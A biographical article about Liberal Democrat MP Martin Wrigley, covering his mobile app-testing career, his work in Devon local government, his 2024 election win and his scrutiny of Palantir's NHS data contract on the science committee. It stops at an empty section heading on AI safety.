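# Martin Wrigley: from the mobile phone industry to the House of Commons

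## Three decades in software and mobile telecoms

Martin Wrigley has been the Liberal Democrat Member of Parliament (MP) for Newton Abbot, in Devon, since 4 July 2024. Before that he worked for more than 30 years in software and mobile telecoms, and he led his local district council. He joined the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 28 October 2024, according to UK Parliament's *Martin Wrigley*. This select committee is a cross-party group of MPs that examines the department responsible for science, digital government and AI policy. It chooses a subject, takes written evidence, questions ministers and outside witnesses, and publishes recommendations, which ministers need not accept.

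### Orange

Wrigley trained as an engineer and still described himself as one in his first Commons speech in October 2024, reprinted in Lib Dem Voice's *Maiden speeches*. He spent most of his career at the mobile phone operator Orange. Standing for Devon County Council, Wrigley (2017) told a meeting of voters that he had worked at Orange for 20 years, "mostly in IT development and management".

Wrigley gave no starting year for his time at Orange. The Open Preservation Foundation (OPF), a later employer, put his service there at "over 20 years" in an appointment notice circulated by its community manager, Becky McGuinness. The operator took the Orange name only in 1994, and the last dated report of him in an Orange job is The Next Web's *Mobile industry-backed App Quality Alliance launches its Quality App Directory for developers* (2 October 2012), so by then he had worked under that name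 for at most 18 years. Either he stayed until 2014 or later, or the figure includes time at the company before it became Orange. The second looks likelier, since he had set up his own consultancy by November 2012 and was running a different organisation by April 2014. No document confirms it, though, and he may have rounded up.

Even less is recorded about his first years in the industry. McGuinness credited him with over 30 years in software by 2017, and Newton Abbot Liberal Democrats' *Martin Wrigley* gives a similar figure for "the hi-tech industry". He would then have started work in about 1987, some five years before he most likely joined Orange. Neither source names an employer from those years. An author's note accompanying a 2014 article, in App Developer Magazine's *Martin Wrigley*, lists only 20 years in software development, perhaps because it leaves out management or other engineering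 work.

The earliest record of his posts that can be dated is from 2009, when the German trade paper Computerwoche quoted him at JavaOne, Sun Microsystems' developer conference, as director of technology with Orange's partner programme. (The report is undated, but it describes a testing scheme from 2004 as five years old.) He had the same title in January 2010. By June he was "director of developer services", a title he kept until at least October 2012. It is unclear whether his work changed with the title.

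The closest available guide to Wrigley's job at Orange is what the company offered outside app developers, because Orange has not published a job description. IT Pro's *Orange developers flock to Cape Canaveral* describes one of the partner programme's camps, which Orange tried to hold twice a year, once in the United States and once in Europe. Developers spent three days with Orange staff and could use a test centre to run final checks on their apps. The Fonecast's *Orange makes it easier for developers to submit their apps* covers the later launch of Orange Partner Connect, which let developers send apps straight to Orange for sale in its international App Shop. It started with Android apps, with Java and BlackBerry apps due to follow in early 2011. Orange offered a 70/30 revenue share and let developers spend part of their earnings on marketing services. Neither report mentions Wrigley,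 so it is unclear how much of this he ran himself.

Wrigley spoke to developers on Orange's behalf. He told Otilia Haraga of the Romanian magazine Business Review that a novel idea and a simple implementation used to be enough, but that an app now also needed good design, full testing and "probably an association with a well known brand". His advice to a Romanian developer hoping to break into the world market was to find good content, deliver it well and publicise it, and he warned that quick, huge success was rare. The advice was sensible, and it also suited Orange, a well-known brand that needed apps for its shop.

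### Common tests for mobile apps

App testing is the best-documented part of Wrigley's time at Orange. Before the iPhone and Android took over, many phone apps ran on Java ME, a cut-down version of Sun's Java software for small devices. Handsets differed in hardware and features, so developers kept separate versions of an app for different models, even though one Java program could in principle run on every phone. The industry called this problem fragmentation. Each operator and phone maker also had its own standards that an app had to meet before it went on sale, which added to the work.

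A single test could cost $200, Computerwoche reported, and Wrigley knew of a developer who maintained 14,000 versions of one product. At that price, testing each version once would cost $2.8 million. At a press conference to promote a new testing method, Wrigley said it had cut costs by up to 50%, but he gave no details of how the saving was measured.

Phone makers had started on a remedy some years earlier. Motorola, Nokia, Siemens, Sony Ericsson and Sun set up the Java Verified programme in March 2004, according to ITWeb's *Wireless industry leaders launch Java Verified programme* (2004). A developer would submit an app once to an approved test house, which checked whether it started properly, how its screens and functions worked, and how it handled security, networks and different languages. Sellers who trusted the result would not need to test the app again. The programme belonged to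 a wider body, the Unified Testing Initiative (UTI). Network operators, including Orange and Vodafone, joined later.

By January 2010 Wrigley chaired UTI and headed the Java Verified management board. He argued for common tests in ADTmag's *AT&T Joins Group To Address Java ME Fragmentation* (2010). He said the industry used to think that a Java program could address only a single handset, but many phones fell into families that were "the same as far as the developer is concerned", so UTI could cut the number of tests without letting worse apps through. Operators and phone makers would get more good apps for their customers, and developers would have fewer requirements to meet. He did not expect fragmentation to disappear, because each new handset with new hardware brought some of it back. The standards bodies dealt with it afterwards, so common tests always run somewhat behind the market.

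UTI became an independent organisation in June 2010. It had previously depended on Sun, and then on Oracle, the software company that bought Sun. The Unified Testing Initiative (2010) announced that it would govern and fund itself, and appointed Ruth Cattell as its first executive director to manage the programmes. Wrigley remained chair, as a representative of one member company. A month later, IEEE-ISTO (2010), a standards organisation that supplied UTI's legal and administrative services, called him "acting chair".

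That same June the group introduced a cheaper test, typically 75 euros, for simple apps. The amount of testing depended on what an app had permission to do. Wrigley explained in the Unified Testing Initiative's *Java Verified Organization Launches 'Simple App' Testing Services* that many apps never used the network or the personal information on a phone, so they could do less damage and needed fewer checks.

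Java's share of the market was already under pressure from the iPhone and Android, and in March 2011 UTI published free guidelines that applied to any kind of phone. They covered connectivity, messaging and calls, user interfaces, language, media, stability, data handling and security, according to Unified Testing Initiative's *UTI Releases Best Practices For Raising Mobile App Quality* (2011). Wrigley said they would serve developers equally well on Java ME, Android or Symbian, the system then common on Nokia phones. The guidelines were for use during development and did not certify anything. UTI asked developers to send in corrections and additions.

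In August 2012 UTI changed its name to the App Quality Alliance, or AQuA. Mobile World Live reported the change as part of a "deeper commitment to quality in app development", with Wrigley as chairman and still at Orange. AQuA also planned a public directory of apps that had passed its tests, which opened that October. According to The Next Web, developers could test their own apps and list them for free, subject to occasional audits by AQuA, or pay one of four test houses for an independent check, at roughly $40 for an app built on a standard template and $250 for a complex one. The tests covered whether an app behaved properly on a phone, not whether it was useful, and the self-tested listings relied largely on the developer's word.

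Some time between then and April 2014, Wrigley moved from chairman to executive director, a job on the paid staff, where Cattell had first served. Two partial lists of AQuA's members from his time as director leave out Orange, so the operator may have left the group too.

Wrigley explained the purpose of the tests most clearly in an interview from this period, TechTarget's *App Quality Alliance compiles mobile testing criteria*, held at a conference in Potsdam. Asked about bad habits among developers, he picked testing under ideal conditions, with the newest phone, a good Wi-Fi connection and plenty of free memory. His example was an app that freezes when the user puts the phone into airplane mode, which he said happened "all too frequently".

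In *Want To Make a High Quality App*, Wrigley (2014) described apps that die when a connection drops, after which the user may end up restarting the phone. Suppose an app fetches train times from a server. When its developer tests it in the office, the server always replies, so the developer never finds out what the app does without a reply. If the app has been programmed to wait for the reply before doing anything else, the screen locks when a passenger opens it in airplane mode.

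A test of the app's main function would miss this fault, because the timetable does work. A tester following a checklist finds it by doing something the developer had no reason to try. The tester cuts the connection while the app is running and checks whether it warns the user and still responds. The train app fails, so the developer adds a time limit on the wait and a "no connection" message, and the tester repeats the step. This takes very little expertise, which mattered to Wrigley. He told TechTarget that app stores had drawn in teams that were good at design but often lacked the engineering background to test beyond the obvious. The criteria gave them "a QA [quality assurance] system in a box".

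Sharing the list among companies also helped developers test for problems they had never met. AQuA's members had recently noticed apps that failed to release a phone's camera after using it, for example, and AQuA could add a check for that. It usually revised the criteria two or three times a year, after members had debated each addition and developers had reviewed the draft. Wrigley wanted the list to be a "complete but minimum set of tests". He said that anyone who followed it would avoid the ten most common errors and more. That is plausible for faults already on the list, but he offered no comparison of apps made with and without it.

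Wrigley's 2014 article lists the ten errors, which AQuA drew from its members' experience and from thousands of tests by three commercial testing companies. Most are mundane, such as unclear text, spelling mistakes, crashes and pictures that distort when the user turns the phone. Two concern openness with users. Wrigley told developers always to include a clear privacy policy explaining what they did with people's data, and never to have an app do things in the background without telling the user, even with good intentions. The article gives no figures for how common each error was.

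AQuA also looked at problems that users could not easily see. In July 2014 it issued six tests of how apps on Android and Apple phones used the network. App Developer Magazine explained that an app which used the phone's radio too much, or sent data inefficiently, could drain the battery and run up data charges.

### The Open Preservation Foundation

Wrigley became executive director of the OPF in September 2017, according to his slides, *Open Preservation Foundation and The Preservation Action Registry* (Wrigley, 2018). McGuinness's notice shows that he was still executive director of AQuA when he took the post and held several unnamed non-executive directorships. The date he left AQuA is not documented.

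The OPF is a non-profit membership body that maintains free software for keeping digital files usable over time. It began in 2010 to carry on the results of an EU research project called PLANETS. Its members in 2018 included the British Library, the UK National Archives, the French national library and Yale University Library. The field was fairly new to Wrigley, who included "expanding my knowledge of the finer points of Digital Preservation" when introducing himself in his slides. He brought experience of software and of running an association whose members paid for shared work. McGuinness described the job as developing the foundation's strategy and tools with the members and the board.

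Two of those tools, JHOVE and veraPDF, check files much as AQuA's checklist was used to check apps. A library might receive thousands of scanned images whose names end in ".tif". JHOVE reads the structure of each file, compares it with the specification for that format, and reports errors such as missing or malformed parts. It also extracts technical details that archivists will need later, such as an image's dimensions. Together, the OPF's tools covered more than a dozen formats, including PDF, JPEG, WAV sound files and saved web pages.

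veraPDF has a narrower job. It tests whether a document meets PDF/A, a version of the PDF format meant for long-term storage. PDF/A requires, for instance, that the file contain the fonts it uses. An ordinary PDF may look perfect today only because the reader's computer happens to have the right font, and in 30 years it may not. veraPDF flags such a file while someone can still fix it. Neither tool can judge the content, so a perfectly valid file may still hold a scan of the wrong page.

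The slides also show how the OPF maintained its software. Users reported bugs, asked for features and sent in test files. A product board chose what to fix, developers made and tested the changes, and the OPF released the result for free. Membership fees, donations and project income paid for this work. Library Learning Space reported that, under Wrigley, the foundation also published a new strategy built around its tools and plans for developing them. It became an affiliate of the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition of open-source software.

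One project from 2018 dealt with a problem he knew from Orange. Archives follow rules about what to do with each kind of file, such as which format to convert it to and which program to use. Two widely used preservation systems, Preservica and Archivematica, stored these rules in incompatible ways, so an archive using one could not share its rules with an archive using the other. The Preservation Action Registry, with funding from the British education technology body Jisc, was meant to provide a shared description of tools, formats and actions that either system could read. Wrigley stressed in his slides that it was "not a single 'Best Practice'". The registry would let archives keep different rules and still exchange them, whereas UTI had aimed to get everyone to accept the same tests. In October 2018 the project was at an early stage, with its basic model unfinished and the OPF looking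 for more organisations to take part.

His successor, Julie Allen, started on 1 December 2021, according to the Open Preservation Foundation's *OPF welcomes Julie Allen as its new Executive Director* (2021). The announcement does not mention Wrigley, so he may have left on that date or earlier.

### Moexco and the Phone-paid Services Authority

Wrigley also had a consultancy, Moexco Ltd, alongside these posts. Companies House's *Company Overview for MOEXCO LIMITED (08284805)* lists it as an information technology consultancy incorporated on 7 November 2012, five weeks after The Next Web had quoted him as an Orange director. There is no record of its clients or of how much time he spent on it. After his election, he declared that he held more than 15% of its shares in an entry in the Commons register of interests, where MPs must disclose outside income and shareholdings. The entry was registered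 on 17 July 2024 (UK Parliament, 2024). A later update records that the interest ended on 17 February 2026 and that the company no longer exists.

As a district councillor, Wrigley also files a declaration with his council. Teignbridge District Council's *Register of interests* (2026), dated 29 June 2026, still lists him as a consultant at Moexco, four months after the company ended. It also lists him as a Devon county councillor, a role that ended in May 2025 according to UK Parliament's Commons register. The council's page evidently carries old entries, so its publication date doesn't show whether a given entry is current.

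This matters for the last of his industry roles, because the council's page is the only evidence for it. The page lists him under employment as a tribunal member of the Phone-paid Services Authority (PSA), which regulated premium rate services, the kind that people pay for through their phone bill. The law firm Wiggin explains in *Ofcom consults on approval of Phone-Paid Services Authority's new Code of Practice* that Ofcom, the communications regulator, had overall responsibility and left day-to-day enforcement to the PSA, which worked from a code of practice.

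Tribunals decided whether a company had broken that code. Wiggin's *Phonepaid Services Authority fines provider who took advantage of vulnerable consumers* summarises one case, in which a sole trader ran a service that connected callers to banks, shops and government benefit lines. The benefit lines were usually free to ring directly, but through the service they cost 7p a minute plus the phone company's own charge, and one caller paid more than £100. The tribunal found six breaches of the code, including one of the rule that protects vulnerable people. The summary does not name the panel, and nothing connects Wrigley to this case or any other.

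There is also no date for his appointment or departure. The May 2026 Commons register lists his council posts and Moexco but no PSA seat, so he was probably not doing paid tribunal work by then. He may have given up the seat before or after he entered Parliament.

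## Local government in Devon and the 2024 election

Wrigley entered politics through local government while still working in the mobile industry, and he has sat on county, district and town councils. Devon County Council runs roads, schools and social care. Teignbridge District Council handles planning applications, housing and rubbish collection. Dawlish Town Council looks after smaller local facilities and gives the larger councils the town's views on their plans.

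### Warren Farm and Dawlish Town Council

The Liberal Democrats' profile of Wrigley dates his involvement in community politics to 2013. He told voters in 2017 that he became involved because of a dispute over Warren Farm, in the Dawlish area. The district council wanted to turn the farm into a "coastal park" and threatened a compulsory purchase. Wrigley objected that this would put the farmer out of business, and argued that landowners who develop their land for housing would normally provide such a park themselves.

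The dispute was still unresolved in July 2016, when, according to Wrigley's *Two weeks on…* (2016), the council had just discussed the park in private. He grouped the dispute with local complaints about traffic and sewage, and said that "councils exist to serve the community and for no other reason". By April 2017, as a candidate in the last days before an election, he was telling voters that the campaign had saved the farm. This is one side's account, but it shows that he entered politics as an opponent of the council he would later lead.

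He won a seat on Dawlish Town Council in 2015 and served for nearly 10 years. He was Mayor of Dawlish for a year, almost certainly from May 2017 to May 2018. *Report of Investigation* (Darsley, 2018) names him as mayor in September 2017, and *New Dawlish mayor elected* (Goddard, 2022) lists Lisa Mayne as mayor for 2018–19. A town mayor chairs the council and represents it in public, but can decide little alone.

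Darsley's report also describes how Wrigley, in that role, questioned the record of a consultation with neighbouring Teignmouth. In September 2017 Dawlish decided to stop funding a company that promoted the two towns jointly. Dawlish had consulted Teignmouth's mayor beforehand, and the notes of that meeting recorded him as speaking for his whole council. Four days after the vote, Wrigley emailed the mayor to ask whether the notes were fair. He apparently got no answer, and asked again in November. In December Teignmouth's clerk told Wrigley that the council had made no decision on the funding, and in January he pointed out the discrepancy at a Dawlish council meeting. Darsley concluded that the notes were wrong. The councillor who had led the consultation said the outcome would have been the same anyway, so Wrigley's persistence helped correct the record but probably came too late to affect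 the funding.

### County and district seats

Wrigley first stood for Devon County Council in May 2017. He complained about the roads, the cycle paths, the closure of care homes and the £2 million he said the county spent on advertising and public relations. The Conservative John Clatworthy beat him by 2,407 votes to 1,479, according to Devon County Council's *Election results 2017*. Four years later he took the seat from the Conservatives by 1,920 votes to 1,818, as Davies (2021) reported in *Local election results*.

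He joined the district council between those two contests by winning a Teignbridge by-election in 2018 with 1,287 votes against a single opponent, according to Who Can I Vote For, a database of election candidates. He then won in Dawlish North East in 2019 and again in 2023. By February 2021 he was the district's portfolio holder for housing, communities and IT, according to Newton Abbot Liberal Democrats' *Candidate* (2021). This made him the member of the council's executive responsible for those services, of which IT was the closest to his earlier career.

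### Leading Teignbridge

At the district election of 4 May 2023, the Liberal Democrats won 26 of the 47 seats, two more than they needed for a majority. No party had held a majority just before the election. The previous leader, the Liberal Democrat Alan Connett, had not stood again, and the party's councillors chose Wrigley to replace him. The full council confirmed him on 23 May by 32 votes to nine, as Henderson (2023) reported in *Dawlish councillor becomes Teignbridge District Council leader*. At least six of his votes must have come from outside his party. His opponent was Richard Daws of the South Devon Alliance, a local party that had just won nine seats.

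Wrigley promised a "community-powered council" in which, for example, volunteers would work on new "garden communities" and town and parish councils would take on environmental projects. He also said he wanted the voices of all 47 councillors to be heard. But when the council chose members to sit on outside organisations at the same meeting, including the Dartmoor National Park Authority, several newly elected councillors said the process had excluded them. Others complained that Liberal Democrats dominated the list. Andrew Swain, a Liberal Democrat colleague, denied that it was a stitch-up. The council passed the list unchanged and invited fresh nominations for some of the places at its next meeting. Henderson quotes no reply from Wrigley.

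Two weeks later, Wrigley asked the executive to defer several items, saying there had not been enough time to consider them properly. They included the council's housing assistance policy, money for a scout hut and the executive's own plan of forthcoming work. Phil Shears, the managing director and the council's most senior official, warned that delay could put residents at a disadvantage, according to Henderson's *Dawlish: Teignbridge District Council leader warned over delays* (2023). The new executive had reason to read the housing policy before adopting it, but a long delay would harm people waiting for housing help. It is not clear how long the items were deferred.

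A lack of money limited what he could do. When he took over, he warned that the council would need to become more efficient, and in February 2024 he used his leader's column to ask how it could keep services running without enough funds. According to Newton Abbot Liberal Democrats, he said Teignbridge stood to lose over £3 million more if central government did what it had suggested.

Wrigley gave up the leadership in July 2024, after about 14 months, and also stepped down as chair of the district's highways and traffic orders committee. He told Dawlish Today that leading the council was "a full-time job in its own right" and that he could not combine it with an MP's workload. His deputy, Richard Keeling, succeeded him. The Conservative group leader, Phil Bullivant, opposed the choice and said the Liberal Democrat executive had failed to deliver important projects since 2023. The report does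 not name the projects, so the charge is hard to assess, and it includes no answer from Wrigley.

Wrigley did not give up all his council seats when he stepped down as leader. He said that each council had asked him in July 2024 not to cause an immediate by-election, because of the expense and to give election staff time to recover from the general election. He resigned from the town council in early 2025, hoping that Dawlish could fill the seat on the same day as the county elections, 1 May. He told Dawlish Today that this would save about £50,000. He did not stand in the county elections, and his term on the county council ended with them.

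The district seat has caused more confusion, partly because old profiles still list posts he no longer holds. He was almost certainly still a district councillor in mid-2026, two years after entering the Commons. Teignbridge District Council included him in its list of members in March 2026 and treated him as a sitting councillor in its register of interests that June, although the register contained old entries. His resignation would also have required a by-election in Dawlish North East, which has not had one since 2023.

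### The 2019 general election

Wrigley had first stood for Parliament in Newton Abbot in December 2019. He came second with 11,689 votes, or 22.2%, according to the BBC's *Newton Abbot*. Anne Marie Morris, the Conservative MP since 2010, won 29,190 votes and a majority of 17,501. The small Renew Party had withdrawn its candidate in his favour under a pact between anti-Brexit parties, but an estimated 57% of the constituency's voters had backed leaving the European Union in 2016.

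Wrigley lost heavily in 2019, but he moved the Liberal Democrats up from third place in 2017 to second. He finished 2,360 votes ahead of Labour, which allowed him to present himself at the next election as the candidate best placed to defeat the Conservatives.

### The 2024 general election

On 4 July 2024 Wrigley won with 15,201 votes, 31.7% of the total, and a majority of 2,246, according to UK Parliament's *Newton Abbot*. (Dawlish Today gave 15,201 as his majority, which is a slip.)

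The constituency's boundaries had changed since 2019, so the two results are not strictly comparable. UK Parliament's *Newton Abbot (13 April 2010 - 30 May 2024) Elections* shows that the new seat lies wholly inside the old one, which lost a small area to Central Devon. Election analysts estimate that on the new boundaries the 2019 Conservative majority would have been 17,456 instead of 17,501, a difference of only 45 votes. The table uses their estimate for 2019.

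| Party (2024 candidate) | 2019 votes, estimated | 2024 votes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrat (Martin Wrigley) | 11,661 (22.2%) | 15,201 (31.7%) | +3,540 |
| Conservative (Anne Marie Morris) | 29,117 (55.6%) | 12,955 (27.0%) | −16,162 |
| Reform UK (Christopher Hilditch) | no candidate | 8,494 (17.7%) | +8,494 |
| Labour (Jacob Cousens) | 9,287 (17.7%) | 7,115 (14.8%) | −2,172 |
| Green (Pauline Wynter) | 1,505 (2.9%) | 2,083 (4.3%) | +578 |
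| South Devon Alliance (Liam Mullone) | no candidate | 1,924 (4.0%) | +1,924 |
| Others | 840 (1.6%) | 220 (0.5%) | −620 |
| Total | 52,410 | 47,992 | −4,418 |

Wrigley went from 17,456 votes behind Morris to 2,246 ahead, a turnaround of 19,702. He gained 3,540 votes, which accounts for 18% of that change, and her losses account for the other 82%. Because turnout fell by 6.8 points, raw votes slightly understate his performance. Measured by vote share, his gain accounts for about a quarter of the change.

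Wrigley needed the extra votes, because his 2019 total would have left him 1,294 behind Morris even after her vote collapsed. If she had kept her 2019 vote, he would have lost by almost 14,000 despite his gain.

Some of his new support probably came from Labour. If he had won every vote that Labour lost, those would make up 2,172 of his 3,540 new votes, and the rest would have come from former Conservatives, supporters of smaller parties or people who had not voted in 2019. The totals do not show who switched.

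It seems more likely than not that Wrigley won because Reform UK, the right-wing party led by Nigel Farage, divided the opposition to him. Reform won 8,494 votes, almost four times his majority. Had it not stood, Morris would have needed a net gain on Wrigley of just over a quarter of those votes. In an invented but not extreme example, if 40% of Reform's voters had chosen Morris, 10% had chosen Wrigley and the other half had stayed at home or backed someone else, Morris would have held the seat by about 300 votes.

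Reform's vote cannot explain the whole Conservative collapse, though. Together the two parties won 21,449 votes, 7,668 fewer than the Conservatives alone in 2019. Even if every Reform voter had previously backed Morris, nearly half of her losses would remain unexplained. The South Devon Alliance mattered less, since Morris would still have lost by 322 votes even with the votes of all its supporters.

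The vote on the other side was also divided, with Labour and the Greens winning 9,198 votes between them. Some of those voters would surely have preferred Wrigley to Morris, but he still won with less than a third of the vote. In 2010 Richard Younger-Ross, then a sitting Liberal Democrat MP, lost Newton Abbot with 20,251 votes, about 5,000 more than Wrigley won with in 2024.

Nationally, the Conservatives lost 251 seats and the Liberal Democrats gained 64, according to the BBC's *Newton Abbot results* (2024). The Conservatives had also twice suspended Morris from their group in Parliament, in 2017 and 2022, according to DevonAir Radio's *Lib Dems overturn large conservative majority to take Newton Abbot from Tories*. The first suspension did her no visible harm, since her majority grew slightly in 2019. The second may have cost her some votes, but its effect can't be separated from the national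 swing using the result alone.

### First speech in the Commons

Wrigley made his first Commons speech on 16 October 2024, according to UK Parliament's *Martin Wrigley Elections won*. New MPs traditionally introduce their constituency in this speech. He spoke about Teignmouth's health services and the coastal railway, which runs beside the sea through Dawlish and Teignmouth. He also talked about fixing broken systems, "as an engineer and a Liberal". In 2017, he had counted getting Network Rail, the railway's owner, to fix long-running tidal flooding at Eastdon among his achievements as a town councillor.

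## The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee and his work on AI and digital policy

Wrigley joined the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 28 October 2024, twelve days after his first speech. Parties share select committee places roughly in proportion to their numbers in the Commons. Each party's MPs choose who fills its places, and the House then approves the names. The House also approves later changes, as it did on 22 June 2026 for several committees, including this one, according to Westminster Brief's *Committees* (2026). All MPs can vote for the chair. Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP and chartered engineer, has chaired the committee since 2024.

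In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, merged the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the committee examined, with the business and trade department and returned digital policy to the culture department (Civil Service World, *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS*, 2026). The committee has since become the Science and Technology Committee. Its inquiries had already reached beyond one department, and Wrigley's most detailed technical questions concerned the NHS.

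A profile built on UK Parliament data lists a second committee membership for Wrigley from 19 January 2026 but does not name the committee. It was most likely the temporary committee that examined the Finance (No. 2) Bill, a tax bill. Parallel Parliament's *Finance (No. 2) Bill (Third sitting)* (2026) shows that he attended it on 29 January. UK Parliament's *Matt Turmaine* lists another member as serving on it from 15 January to 3 February, so Wrigley may have joined a few days late as a replacement. If so, his membership ended in February, and the science committee is the only select committee he sits on.

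Wrigley does not seem to be a Liberal Democrat spokesperson on any subject. When he and Joshua Reynolds proposed an addition to the tax bill in January 2026, the amendment paper in Parallel Parliament's *Finance (No. 2) Bill 2024-26* listed Reynolds as the party's spokesperson for investment and trade but gave no such title for Wrigley.

### Questioning Palantir and NHS England

Palantir is a US data and AI company that began in intelligence and military work. In 2023 a consortium it led won a £330 million contract to supply the NHS in England with a Federated Data Platform. A hospital may keep its waiting list, staff rota and operating theatre bookings in separate systems that cannot exchange information. The platform converts data from each system into a common form and shows it together. A manager with an empty theatre on Thursday can then find a patient ready for surgery and a surgeon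 on duty. Ideally, the booking goes back into the hospital's own system automatically.

Louis Mosley, who leads Palantir's business in the UK and Europe, appeared before the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 July 2025 for its inquiry into digital government. According to the committee's transcript, *Oral evidence* (2025), Wrigley began by describing the product in older terms, as a "super data warehouse" with AI analysis on top. He said it copied extracts from NHS systems to Amazon's cloud servers and worked on the copies, to avoid disturbing the systems hospitals relied on daily. Mosley told him he had summarised it "extremely well". Wrigley replied that he had been designing and building such systems for 40 years, though the figure would be closer to 38 if he started work in about 1987.

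After other members had asked how Palantir protected the extracts, Wrigley asked what happened to the results. Mosley had said that each NHS trust, the body that runs a group of hospitals, decided who could see its data. But if an analysis combines the waiting lists of ten trusts, it is unclear who controls the combined list. Mosley answered that the same access rules and audit trail followed the data through every later stage. His answer explains how the software would enforce a decision about access but leaves open who would make it.

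Wrigley also doubted that the NHS would ever take over development of the analysis. "I think it will be Palantir forever," he said, so he found Mosley's claim that the company earned only licence fees "a little light". Mosley said that thousands of NHS analysts and other users worked with the platform, that the NHS now ran many parts of the core data management without Palantir, and that partner companies did most of the training in hospitals.

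Wrigley based part of his challenge on things he had heard. Mosley had cited a Cabinet Office system for tracking goods at the border as proof that a customer could leave easily, but Wrigley understood that Palantir had resisted closing the system. He had also been told that a spending condition required the NHS to build its own replacement within seven years. He named no source for either claim, and Mosley's reply did not address them.

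Wrigley called a phrase on Palantir's website "profoundly worrying". It referred to dragging and dropping between Foundry, the software behind the NHS platform, and Gotham, Palantir's defence product. The Conservative Kit Malthouse later asked whether Palantir's AI could help a military customer pick out individuals to attack, and Wrigley interjected that "drag and drop can deliver that". Mosley confirmed that military users could move data between the two products seamlessly. But the exchange produced no evidence that anyone had moved NHS data into a defence system, and Mosley had said earlier that nobody could see a trust's data without its permission.

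Wrigley put the staffing question again to officials from NHS England, the body then running the health service. Alex Crossley, its director of transformation strategy, said that the NHS had about 38,000 digital and data professionals and that Palantir worked with a very large number of colleagues. Wrigley objected that he had asked how many people worked on the Palantir system and understood it, excluding staff who looked after the old systems supplying the data, but he never got a number. He said that without people who understood the system the NHS could not replace the supplier, and that it was walking towards lock-in "with a blindfold on".

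He also asked whether contracts should stop senior civil servants from taking "nice jobs with Palantir". Vin Diwakar, a national director at NHS England, pointed to the advisory committee that vetted such moves. "But it never says no," Wrigley replied, and Diwakar declined to comment.

His last question was about the "solutions exchange", a marketplace where other companies could offer applications that run on the platform. He understood that the original contract had included it and asked why it was late. Crossley thought it was already active but promised to check. Almost a year later, on 16 June 2026, Wrigley attended a Health and Social Care Committee hearing on the platform as a guest. Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist who chairs the Open Data Institute, told the hearing that rival suppliers still had no real opportunity to compete through the exchange (*Oral evidence*, 2026).

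The same hearing clarified the risk of lock-in. Mosley had rated the technical risk "extremely low" in 2025 because the NHS owned its data and the code written to process it, and could export both. He conceded that the NHS would need to replace the connections to hospital systems. Matt Hennessy, the chief data officer for NHS Greater Manchester, compared the platform to a bank vault in which customers use some of the bank's tools. Customers who change banks can take the contents but must leave those tools behind. Hennessy agreed that organisations that had little technology before the platform were most at risk. Leaving is therefore possible but could be slow and expensive, which is close to what Wrigley feared.

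The platform may still be worth having. Diwakar credited it with about 75,000 additional operations at the trusts that had adopted it. Sarah Scobie of the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, told the 2026 hearing that a proper evaluation, which the NHS had only just commissioned, was needed to be sure what would have happened without the platform.

### The call to end the contract

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026), published on 3 June, named Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among a few large suppliers on which the public sector depended, and said the government seemed "worryingly comfortable" with this. It singled out Palantir's growing presence as "an unacceptable point of weakness". According to UK Parliament's *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026), the committee's main recommendations were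 that ministers should use a break clause in 2027 to end Palantir's NHS contract, then build a replacement or find a British supplier. They should also adopt a strategy against lock-in across the public sector.

"Break clause" was a loose term. At the June hearing the Labour MP Ben Coleman said he understood that the contract would run out in 2027 unless the government extended it, first by two years and then by one year at a time. Hennessy thought this was a good description, though he did not know the contract in detail. On this reading, the committee was asking ministers not to extend the contract.

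The committee said it had not based its conclusion on ideology or the quality of Palantir's products. Yet it also found "a clear mismatch with UK values", citing the company's work for US immigration services and its co-founder Peter Thiel's hostility to the NHS, according to Good Law Project's *MPs call for government to kick Palantir out of the NHS* (2026). These positions are hard to reconcile. The argument about dependence holds without the one about values, since relying too heavily on a supplier would be risky whatever its politics.

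All of this was the committee's collective view. Several members had pressed Palantir on lock-in, and it is unclear which passages Wrigley influenced. Speaking for himself, he told Good Law Project, which campaigns against the contract, that contradictions in Palantir's evidence made it an "unreliable partner". He added that "the cost of inaction is more than the cost of carrying on". He presumably meant that keeping Palantir would cost more than replacing it, since inaction and carrying on would be the same thing, but he gave no figures.

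He also warned, in comments to the Guardian, that US authorities could use an American law to make a technology company hand over information, according to an AFP report published by AJ Bell, *UK urged to end NHS contract with US AI firm Palantir*. He gave the example of a trial of Palantir's software at the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the regulator that investigates financial crime. AFP does not name the law, but the description fits the CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets US authorities demand data that an American provider controls even if it is stored abroad.

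Palantir replied that encryption meant it was "not technically possible" to comply without the FCA's direct involvement. If only the FCA holds the keys, that is a good answer for stored data. But software normally has to decrypt data to analyse it, so the protection also depends on who controls the computers during analysis. The reply did not cover the NHS. In July 2025 Onwurah had asked Mosley whether a foreign government could seize NHS data by legal means. He replied that trusts controlled access to their data, and she told him he had "not quite answered the question". He then told another member that the data stayed in London. Keeping data in Britain does not by itself protect it from a US court order to an American company.

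Mosley accused the committee of putting "the politics of the playground before public services". The government was more receptive and was reviewing the contract within a week, according to Constantin (2026) in *UK reviews its £330M NHS deal with Palantir*. In July the Health and Social Care Committee also urged ministers to find an alternative by the spring, according to Morning Star's *Health Committee urges government to cut ties with Palantir*. Wrigley was not a member of that committee but had been a guest at its hearing.

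In its formal response, the government neither promised nor ruled out using the clause. It did agree to draw up a strategy against lock-in, with more use of open standards, according to UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026), published on 22 October.

On 16 November, the health minister James Frith announced that the contract would end in March 2029 and spoke of the NHS's "over-dependence" on one supplier, as Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026) reported. The search for a new supplier will begin in late 2027, according to Stan's *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (2026). The committee had at least helped to persuade ministers to plan for a replacement, but Palantir would stay two years longer than the committee wanted. Hegarty (2026), in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*, objected that ministers could have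 ended the deal at once.

The government decided to extend Palantir's NHS contract because a review had found that changing suppliers within four months would be too disruptive, according to Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir’s NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026), which cited the Financial Times. The government was partly responsible for the shortage of time, as five months had passed since the committee's report. But even an immediate decision might not have left enough time. Shadbolt had said in June that a fully British replacement by 2027 would be "a stretch".

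### The AI safety debate

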